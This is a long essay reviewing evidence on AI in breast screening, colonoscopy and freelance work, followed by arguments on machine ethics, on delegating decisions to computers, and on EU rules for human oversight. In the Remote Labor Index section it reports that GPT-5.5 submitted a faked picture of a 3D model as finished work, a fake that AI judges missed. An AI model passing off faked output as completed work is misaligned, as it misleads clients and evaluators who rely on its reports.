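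The raw counts make the gain in sensitivity harder to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 found without it in a group of nearly the same size. But only 11 fewer cancers appeared later, 82 instead of 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years without AI. Some women will have had a dangerous tumour removed early, and others may have been treated for one that would never have harmed them. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

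It also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists and the AI complemented each other. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to showing this. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, one radiologist with AI in that study found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The radiologist seems to have added a little to the AI, but the intervals overlap, and these figures don't include false alarms.

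Sánchez suggests why AI helps in screening but did so little for the doctors with GPT-4. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can easily check it by looking at the spot. Checking a fluent diagnosis of a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results. It implies that how hard the AI's output is to check matters at least as much as how accurate it is.

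### Whole projects

In all of these studies, a person was still reading, classifying or diagnosing. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead measured how often AI can do an entire job on its own. They collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis, buying most of them from freelancers. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version.

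In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 16.1 per cent, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 per cent.

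The rise is partly due to better models and partly due to how they were run. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client, checked the files against the brief and sent them back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three times as much as the other models. A company that wanted to replace freelancers could legitimately use the same methods, but the index therefore measures whole systems and budgets as well as models.

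The projects also cover only part of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out anything that needed a conversation with the client, physical work, or a long wait to see whether it had succeeded. The index doesn't cover the work of a designer whose client keeps changing the brief, for example. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

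Even so, a rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months is very fast, and it concerns full substitution, with no person involved between the brief and the finished product. The index has no results for freelancers who use AI, so it doesn't show whether they would do even better.

Somebody also has to work out which 41 per cent to accept. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, tried using AI as the judge in July and found that it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model itself. Clients who can't do that have to take the work on trust.

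### Wrong answers and lost skills

People often accept wrong answers from AI even when they could have found the right ones. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' confidence. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

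AI can also mislead people when it fails to flag something. Ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The readers apparently took the absence of a mark as some evidence that there was no cancer.

These experimenters deliberately used far more AI errors than a radiologist would meet at work, so their results show what happens when the AI is wrong but are little help in judging whether it does more good than harm overall. The Swedish trial is a better guide to that, and its results were favourable. In another experiment, doctors given the same bad advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the tendency to be misled is not specific to AI advice.

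Training might help people work with AI, but it doesn't fully protect them from its errors. All 44 doctors in one randomised trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they still reasoned less accurately when the researchers planted serious errors in a language model's suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

The evidence on lost skills is thinner. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight them on the screen during a colonoscopy. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 per cent when they did not. Budzyń and colleagues studied how endoscopists who were used to the software performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres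 in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived, 1,443 in total. The share in which the 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, and the interval, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, excludes zero. But the procedures were not randomised, so the patients examined without the software after it arrived may have differed from those examined before. Three months is also too short to know whether the effect lasts. Sánchez found no other direct study of skill loss in medicine that met the review's criteria.

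Amin's model helps show why the kind of skill matters. In the example where the person and the AI both have a precision of 1, suppose the person forgets a fifth of what they know, so that their precision drops to 0.8. If they lose only knowledge that the AI lacks, the overlap stays at 0.6 and the loss with AI rises from 0.467 to 0.510. The AI alone has a loss of 0.500, so adding the person now makes the result worse. If they lose only knowledge that the AI shares, the overlap falls to 0.4 and the loss with AI improves slightly, to 0.459, because less knowledge is counted twice. In either case, the person does worse without the AI, with a loss of 0.556 instead of 0.500. Budzyń and colleagues measured only colonoscopies without AI, so we can't tell from their result which kind of knowledge the endoscopists were losing.

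## Does an AI need ethical reasoning if it replaces people, or if it only helps them?

Researchers can count the tumours that a radiologist finds with and without AI, but they cannot determine by counting alone how many needless scans are worth accepting to find one more tumour, because that is partly an ethical judgment. On a common view, a machine that replaces the radiologist has to make such judgments, while one that only helps can leave them to the radiologist.

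### The usual argument

For a substitute, the argument has three steps:

1. A system that works in a person's place will meet cases in which its choice makes somebody better or worse off.
2. No person is there to make the choice.
3. The system therefore needs ethical reasoning of its own.

For an aid, it leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. The person who uses an aid makes the final choice.
2. All of the ethical judgment goes into that final choice.
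3. The aid therefore needs no ethical reasoning.

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued that AI that replaces people needs ethical reasoning because modern machines are so complex. Hundreds of engineers may work on one machine and different companies may supply its parts, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole will respond to a new situation. They wrote that "ethical subroutines", a phrase they borrowed from *Star Trek*, become more important as such systems work more independently and in more places. They left open whether a machine could be truly ethical, and saw the engineering problem as making machines act as if they were moral agents.

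Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008) places technologies on two axes, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. The magazine Yale Scientific defines autonomy as what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity as the range of inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither. A thermostat can turn on a furnace and responds to temperature, but not to anything ethical. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and hardly any ethical sensitivity. According to Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, designers can build acceptable behaviour into a machine, known as operational morality, as long as they can predict every situation it will meet. When they can't, the machine needs functional morality, the ability to assess and respond to ethical considerations itself.

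The argument for increasing a machine's ethical sensitivity with its autonomy, as the axes suggest, depends on whether its designers can predict the situations it will meet. A machine can run for years without a person and never meet a situation its designers didn't foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* calls the step from "machines are ethically relevant" to "we need a machine ethics" a "risky inference". The inference is sound if machine ethics only means designing machines with ethics in mind, but much weaker if it means building machines that reason about ethics.

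### Deciding in advance

The software in the third clinic books scans without a doctor present, but people made the ethical judgment when they set its threshold. The argument about substitutes leaves out that earlier judgment because it equates having no person present at the moment of choice with no human having decided anything.

One of Wallach and Allen's own examples has this problem. *Moral Machines*, a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how they use the American power blackout of 2003, when control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. The example shows that machines sometimes act before anyone can stop them. But engineers could improve those procedures beforehand, for instance by giving priority to the lines that supply hospitals, without making any power plant able to reason about hospitals.

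Allen and colleagues also asked what an out-of-control driverless train should do if there were five workers on one track and a child on the other. An operator can make this situation very unlikely by fencing the track, keeping workers off it while trains are running, and programming trains to stop when anything seems wrong. Stopping is fairly harmless for a train, but much less so for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a machine that keeps a patient breathing.

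Designers can also send unusual cases to a person. Colin Allen once drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card until he reached a petrol station almost 2,000 miles from home, where the company's computer rejected it. He phoned the company, and an employee heard his explanation and removed the block. Allen and colleagues told this story to show that machines already make decisions that affect people, and asked how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. The card system was tolerable without ethical reasoning because its mistake did little harm and Allen could reach someone who corrected it, whereas a patient refused an operation might die before anyone heard the appeal.

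An AI that replaces people therefore needs its own ethical reasoning only if people can't foresee the cases it will face well enough to decide them in advance, and can't step in before it does serious harm. Even then, people could decide not to use it. Allen and colleagues accepted this, writing that if moral machines turn out to have clear limits, people will need to take a larger part in the decisions.

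### One bed and two patients

The argument about aids assumes that all of the ethical judgment goes into the final choice. Search engines are a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that they influence what people see by ordering the results. People still choose which result to open, but they rarely choose one that is ranked far down the list.

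Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. A 35-year-old woman has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with the bed and 70 per cent without it. A 70-year-old man has a 60 per cent chance with it and 20 per cent without. If they survive, she can expect another 45 years of life and he can expect another 10. Even if software only assists the doctor, who makes the decision, each of the four stages of information processing contains an ethical choice that the doctor may never notice.

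The software gets its information from monitors and laboratory results. It doesn't receive the nurses' notes, which record that the man doesn't want to be put on a ventilator. It also receives nothing from a smaller hospital twenty miles away, where a third patient needs the same bed. Whoever chose the data sources decided whose needs would count, and that patients' wishes would not, perhaps without seeing this as an ethical decision.

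At the analysis stage, the software has to estimate something, and the order of the patients depends on what it estimates.

| What the software ranks patients by | Woman, 35 | Man, 70 | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving with the bed | 90% | 60% | The woman |
| How much the bed improves the chance of surviving | 20 points | 40 points | The man |
| Expected years of life that the bed adds | 9 | 4 | The woman |

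All three rankings use the same medical facts. The first favours patients who will probably do well, the second favours those the bed would help most, and the third gives more weight to the young. A doctor who sees only a "priority score" of 83 for one patient and 71 for the other can't tell which ranking produced the scores.

The doctor then selects a patient, but the designers have decided how to present the choice. They could put one name at the top with a button to accept it, or show both patients without a recommendation. They could treat a difference of one point as decisive, or call it a tie and draw lots. If they list only patients who are waiting, the doctor is not prompted to consider moving somebody who already has a bed.

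Finally, the software carries out the decision by reserving the bed. It could wait ten minutes so that a colleague can object, and schedule a new assessment for the patient who missed out. Or it could reserve the bed at once and drop that patient from the list. This seemingly administrative choice affects whether that patient gets the next bed.

A doctor who knows about these choices can correct for some of them, and a screen that showed all three rankings would help. The software's designers and the hospital need to reason about ethics and tell the doctor what they decided. The software itself would need ethical reasoning only if the right thing to show varied from patient to patient in ways nobody could foresee. The same condition applies to software that replaces the doctor.

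### Programs that compare cases

An aid can also be useful because it deals with ethics explicitly. The American computer scientist Bruce McLaren built two programs of this kind. Truth-Teller, which he developed with Kevin Ashley in the 1990s, compares two situations where someone must decide whether to tell the truth. Given a description of the people involved, their relationships, and the reasons for and against telling the truth, it writes a comparison of which reasons the cases share and which apply in only one, such as a professional duty to the person who would be deceived. Professional ethicists rated these comparisons as reasonable, but not as good as those written by graduate students.

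McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, covers engineering ethics. Its library contains cases already judged by a review board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. In one case, tenants sued their landlord over building defects, and the landlord's lawyer hired an engineer to inspect the building. The engineer found serious structural problems, and the lawyer told the engineer to keep them confidential. When a user enters a new case in a restricted vocabulary, SIROCCO retrieves earlier cases and sections of the society's code of ethics that seem relevant. It gives no verdict, because McLaren wanted people to reach their own.

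These programs work with ethical considerations but have almost no autonomy. The usual argument, that only machines that act alone need ethical reasoning, doesn't cover them. An intensive care doctor might well benefit from a similar program that retrieved earlier disputes over beds and an ethics committee's reasons for its decisions. But retrieval also involves selection. An engineer who uses SIROCCO sees precedents from one professional body in one country, and may never think of a case that the program fails to find.

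### Whether to build artificial moral agents

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, the robot ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) rejected all the reasons that machine ethicists had offered for building moral machines. They used "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons morally about a situation without live input from a person, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. They called for a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have this ability. Formosa and Ryan (2021) replied point by point in *Making Moral Machines*, arguing that some machines should have ethical reasoning and others, such as toasters, should not.

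The disagreement is partly about words. In a joint reply, the machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) applied the term "artificial moral agent" even to machines merely built to avoid unethical consequences. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not object to such machines, but would call them safe robots.

Machine ethicists had described moral machines as inevitable, because robots will work in hospitals, homes and wars. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that a machine can work in an ethically charged place without having an ethical role. A therapy dog in a care home has to be gentle and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about right and wrong. Their other example was Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator if a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Formosa and Ryan agreed that Corti only advises, but pointed to self-driving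 cars, which may have to act in an emergency before a person could take over. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that moral machines are not inevitable, because people choose whether to give machines ethical roles. But they dismiss the ethics of Corti too quickly, because somebody had to decide how many false alarms to accept for each heart attack it detects.

The two sides also disagree about whether safety is enough. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people already make machines safe by putting guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, and by keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Formosa and Ryan reply that a merely safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't rescue anyone who falls in either. A robotic triage nurse has to weigh one patient's safety against another's, and a care robot that considers only safety will pressure a patient to take medicine the patient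 has the right to refuse. These cases show that an ethical choice remains after engineers have made a machine as safe as they can.

Formosa and Ryan don't show that the machine has to make the triage choice, since a hospital could write the triage rule itself. Their example of a simple artificial moral agent is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They regard this as an explicit utilitarian judgment about the value of human life. But an engineer could produce the same behaviour with a fixed rule, and the judgment would then be the engineer's.

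Unpredictable machines are a harder problem, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would solve it by restricting where they operate. The designers of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, may not know what it will do next, but it can only make moves in Go. Robbins later gave the example of a dishwasher, which works inside a box where it can't hit anybody. For self-driving cars, the equivalent would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zone would be left with human drivers, who they expect will be more dangerous. They add that a car inside it could still break down in front of another. This is their best argument, because it shows that restricting a machine can also cause deaths. Still, better driving would account for most of the lives that self-driving cars might save, with or without ethical reasoning.

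In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) concluded that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence but may manage in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less. Those may also be the areas where people can most easily write the rules in advance.

Neither side has a strong argument about public trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that we trust people but only rely on objects, because we feel betrayed when a person lets us down but disappointed when a machine does. Formosa and Ryan think people can both rely on machines and trust them, but admit that ethical reasoning might make a machine less trustworthy. For example, a care robot might decide it is ethical to deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

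A moral machine might also prevent people from misusing it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone can define misuse well enough. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks at home and is trying to escape a violent partner, but her car won't start because it has a breathalyser. Formosa and Ryan reasonably reply that a fixed rule traps her, and that a car able to consider her situation might let her go. But the car would have to know about the partner, and any drunk driver could claim to be escaping violence. An emergency override that alerts the police might protect her better than giving the car ethical reasoning.

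Some machine ethicists expect machines to be better at ethics than people because machines don't get tired or angry. Critics object that nobody could establish this without a known standard of moral truth, that moral judgment may require emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply with the example of a driver who has a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child. The driver acts on instinct, but a self-driving car may have time to weigh ethical considerations, so it could do better whatever the nature of moral truth. This is a fair reply for emergencies, but most ethical decisions allow hours or days, and for many of those Formosa and Ryan themselves would prefer a machine that advises people as they discuss what to do.

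The remaining reason is that trying to build moral machines might teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because emotion and circumstance influence human moral judgment so much that ethical theories describe it poorly. Formosa and Ryan answer that the attempt can reveal principles that experts follow but have never stated. They may be right, but the proposed moratorium covers only commercial sales, so researchers could still do this work in a laboratory.

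### Moral importance without agency

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. She uses the traditional account, in which an action has to meet five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; something happens outwardly, such as a bodily movement; the mental states cause this outward event; the event has an effect; and the effect falls on somebody whom it can help or harm. Computers can meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. Johnson gives most weight to the intention to act, which she thinks comes from freedom. For example, two men might have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, but only one of them forms the intention to shoot her.

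Johnson nevertheless rejects the idea that machines are neutral. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. The designer, the mine and its users act together. She applies the same analysis to a program that learns better ways of breaking into computers, since it learns in the way somebody programmed it to.

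Her claim that computers can never be moral agents is the weaker part of her argument. She allows that some computers may not be deterministic, and says we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom. This is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't show that they never can be. Her account of designers and users doesn't depend on this claim, and it fits the intensive care software well. Brey (2014) similarly calls artefacts "moral factors" rather than agents, although he thinks some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation.

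Whether a machine is an agent matters for deciding who is responsible, but it doesn't determine whether the machine needs ethical reasoning. A robot working alone on a ward at night needs some way to choose between two patients who call for help at the same time, even if it has no intentions.

### Assistants that advise and act

A general-purpose assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can help a person decide and then act in their place a few minutes later. A woman might ask one for advice about her father, who has dementia and keeps leaving the house at night. It suggests a door alarm, a tracking device or a live-in carer, and she chooses the tracker. She then asks it to order one, tell her brother and cancel their father's evening class. In giving advice, the assistant chooses which options to present and may not mention that her father has a say. It later decides how to word the message to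 her brother, which she may not read before it is sent.

The ways of making a narrow substitute acceptable don't work very well for an assistant. Developers can't foresee every conversation or limit the assistant to a controlled setting. They can make it ask before it spends money or sends a message, but it can't ask about everything, and people who use Claude Code already let it make most of the decisions about how to do the work. An assistant also needs some ethical sensitivity to recognise which choices are serious enough to raise with the user.

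An AI that only helps people still needs ethical reasoning. It can't rely on the user to supply all the ethical judgment, because other people sometimes need protection from the user. A language model might help somebody build a virus or commit fraud, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI ethics notes. The worry that machines will overrule people is a good reason for an assistant to refuse rarely, but not for it to leave every ethical question to the user.

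The conclusion about substitutes therefore applies to general-purpose assistants even when they only give advice. They need to recognise and weigh ethical considerations in situations nobody planned for, which is roughly what Moor meant by an explicit ethical agent. They don't need to be moral agents in Johnson's sense. Some researchers argue that language models lack essential features of moral agency, partly because they don't generate their own norms. Even if that is true, the woman's assistant should be able to recognise that her father might object to being tracked.

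## Which decisions, if any, should never be left to a machine?

Even if an assistant recognises that a father would object to being tracked, it could still be wrong to let the assistant decide whether to track him. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in 1976 that some decisions belong to people however clever computers become. James Moor replied in 1979 that whether computers should make a decision depends mainly on how well they make it.

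### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, an early chatbot, in 1966 and was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Reviewing the book, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) described its subject as the immorality of using computers for tasks that only people ought to do.

In his best-known passage, which *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes at length, Weizenbaum accepted that computers could do the work of judges and psychiatrists and might sometimes reach "correct" decisions. But he argued that they would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that the limits on what computers should do are ethical, not technical. Berry suggests calling such tasks ethically uncomputable. Unlike mathematical uncomputability, this concerns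 what people should permit a computer to do.

Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs, because a computer learns about the world through different experiences from a person's. On this view, a judge who sends a mother to prison knows something about losing a child's company that no computer could learn from the case file. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI, Weizenbaum pointed out that his book set no upper bound on a computer's intelligence.

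Weizenbaum had another reason for opposing psychotherapy by computer. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses. He wrote that surgeons who spend years cutting and sewing may come to see their patients as objects, and he feared that people whose therapist was a machine would come to see themselves that way.

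The book also contains a more cautious argument, that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. This argument might justify waiting until someone does, but it can't support the words "always and necessarily".

### Ability and power

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) disputed the view that computers don't make decisions at all, using the example of a draughts program written by Arthur Samuel. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula, and adjusted the weights with experience until it beat a champion. Moor saw no reason to deny that this was deciding, since a slow and patient person could choose moves in the same way.

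Moor distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, and thought people confused the two when they objected that humans really make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Many Americans may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Similarly, a clinic that lets software book scans has given it power, whether or not it has much ability.

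Moor treated computers' ability to make decisions as an empirical matter. He briefly considered the halting problem, a proven limit on what computers can work out, but noted that it seems to limit people too. The relevant comparison is between computers and people, and in 1979 he thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision.

When a decision has clear standards, we can judge competence by a record of results. A gambler who routinely picks the winning horse doesn't need to give reasons. Reasons matter more when the standards are fuzzy. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, but a colleague can ask why one essay got a B. Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on antibiotics. It could explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had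 reached its conclusion, and experts in a preliminary evaluation found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable.

Moor wrote that Weizenbaum's objection "confuses lack of information with lack of competence". A well-informed outsider can be competent, and a computer may be very good at treating infections without ever having one. A computer judge might one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. This may never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown that it was impossible.

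This is a good reply to the claim that alien grounds must be bad grounds, but the grounds are harder to check now. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that had produced its advice. A language model's explanation is more generated text and may not reflect how the model produced its answer, so an evaluator would also have to test whether the answer changes when the stated reason no longer applies.

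Moor's reply is less effective against the objection that nobody holds the grounds for a computer's decision. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer without consciousness, pain or emotion cannot understand the full weight of moral reasons, so its decisions differ in nature from a person's even if they are no worse. A convicted man may want more than the right sentence; he may also want to be heard by someone who can understand what prison is like and could show mercy. A record of accurate sentences would not refute this objection, because it concerns what people owe each other. But it applies much better to punishment than to prescribing antibiotics, where most patients just want the right drug.

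### Moor's three dubious maxims

Even if a computer is competent to make a decision, people still have to decide whether to give it the power. Moor considered three general limits on that power and found each plausible, but rejected them all.

The first was that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer could competently decide which shoe somebody puts on first, but life would be worse for it. Moor thought, however, that if a computer diagnosed illnesses and chose treatments so much better than people that it saved many lives, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people would rather do so themselves. That argument is convincing when applied to doctors who enjoy diagnosis, but less convincing when applied to a patient who would rather have six good months than two years of chemotherapy, because predicting survival more accurately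 doesn't give anyone the right to make that choice for the patient.

The second maxim Moor considered would bar computers from making any decision that people make more competently. He objected that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to make people do it.

The third, that computers should never make decisions people cannot override, seemed to him the most reasonable. As a counterexample, he described a world in which computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and accidents rise sharply whenever people take over. In that world, it would be better to make overriding the computer practically impossible.

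As the car example suggests, people may sometimes do well to give up the power to reverse a single decision, but it doesn't follow that they should give up the power to stop delegating. Even if passengers can't grab the wheel, parliament can still take the cars off the road. If a faulty update made the cars dangerous, the safety record that had justified removing the steering wheels would no longer apply, and somebody would need to be able to withdraw the cars.

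### Goals and means

The one limit Moor accepted was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. People judge all other decisions by these goals and values, and have no further standard for judging the goals and values themselves. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they should not let a computer decide, for instance, to promote computer welfare at the expense of human welfare. Moor thought this limit would rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

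Setting priorities is the difficulty, and it comes up far more often than changing goals. In the intensive care unit with one free bed, which patient came first depended on the ranking chosen, and an instruction to save as much life as possible doesn't settle which ranking to use.

Bail decisions have the same structure. Before a trial, a judge must either release the defendant or keep her in jail. Software can estimate the chance that she will fail to return to court, and researchers can compare its estimates with what released defendants do. But someone also has to decide how high that chance must be to justify jailing a person whom no court has convicted. That decision requires weighing liberty against public order, and software that recommends "release" or "detain" already has such a threshold built into it.

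Almost half a century after Moor's paper, Deborah Johnson, who argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents, concluded in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that people cannot keep to his limit, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The bail example supports her. If the limit covers every priority, a computer may not make any trade-off that people haven't already settled, but if it covers only the most general goals, software may decide how much a person's liberty is worth.

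Moor's own distinction between ability and power suggests a better version of the limit. Software could work out what a priority implies in an unusual case, or propose a different priority, as long as people keep the power to make the final decision and change it later. Legislators might set and publish the level of risk that justifies detention, leave the risk estimates to software, and let a court reopen any case. Nobody could list every trade-off in advance, so an official would also have to look for trade-offs the software had made without being asked. Finding them would be much harder with a general-purpose assistant than with bail software that has a single threshold.

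### Responsibility

Moor believed the real danger of handing decisions to computers was that people would stop taking responsibility for those decisions. Computers cause things to happen but are not legally or morally responsible, and "one cannot sue a computer". People therefore have a continuing duty to ask what a computer is competent to do, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better to use a computer than a person for a given decision. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when the computer had only listed the 20 per cent of employees with the least seniority. He also expected economic pressure to discourage people from asking these questions.

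The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, and then nobody meets that condition for being held responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose one commits a war crime by bombing soldiers who have surrendered. Blaming the programmers seems unfair if they warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, and so does blaming the commanding officer if the weapon chose for itself. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using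 such weapons would be unethical.

One reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use something unpredictable. Someone who lets a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground is to blame if it bites, even if nobody could have predicted the bite. The law can also make manufacturers pay for damage whether or not they were at fault. These answers cover negligence and compensation, leaving cases where everyone took proper care and the weapon still killed the wrong people. For such cases, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), ask whether the weapon redistributes risk fairly, rather than treating responsibility as the crucial question. They think some weapons would. People already accept that a carefully built bridge may collapse without anyone deserving punishment. The gap in responsibility seems real but fairly small, and it is a better argument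 for strict testing and compulsory insurance than for a general ban.

Requiring a person to approve each decision can put the blame on the wrong person, even if it seems to close the gap. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. A doctor who has to approve one of the software's decisions every minute would be blamed for missing a tumour they had no time to look for.

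### What the rules require

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing someone a loan can be such a decision. The right does not apply if a contract requires the automated decision, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

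These safeguards exist mainly because the person affected deserves a hearing, and a nominal check doesn't provide one. An employee who approves 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. European regulators' guidance therefore says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

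The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, says the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The Council was still discussing a revised text in late May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

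Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) aims instead to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The article doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could be especially damaging.

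Article 14 is law but does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 will cover systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

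Article 14 aims to reduce risk, so it can be judged by its results. A person who checks a more accurate AI can make those results worse. The article's remedy for people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is to help overseers "remain aware" of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is effective. A hospital could therefore have a trained overseer and a working stop button without making any patient safer.

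The AI Act is firmer about courts. Recital 61, part of the explanatory text that guides how courts read the law, allows AI to support judges but not replace them, and leaves the final decision to a human. This is close to Weizenbaum's position. If the reason is that a defendant deserves a human judge, it will still hold when software predicts reoffending better than judges do. But a judge who approves whatever the software recommends won't satisfy it.

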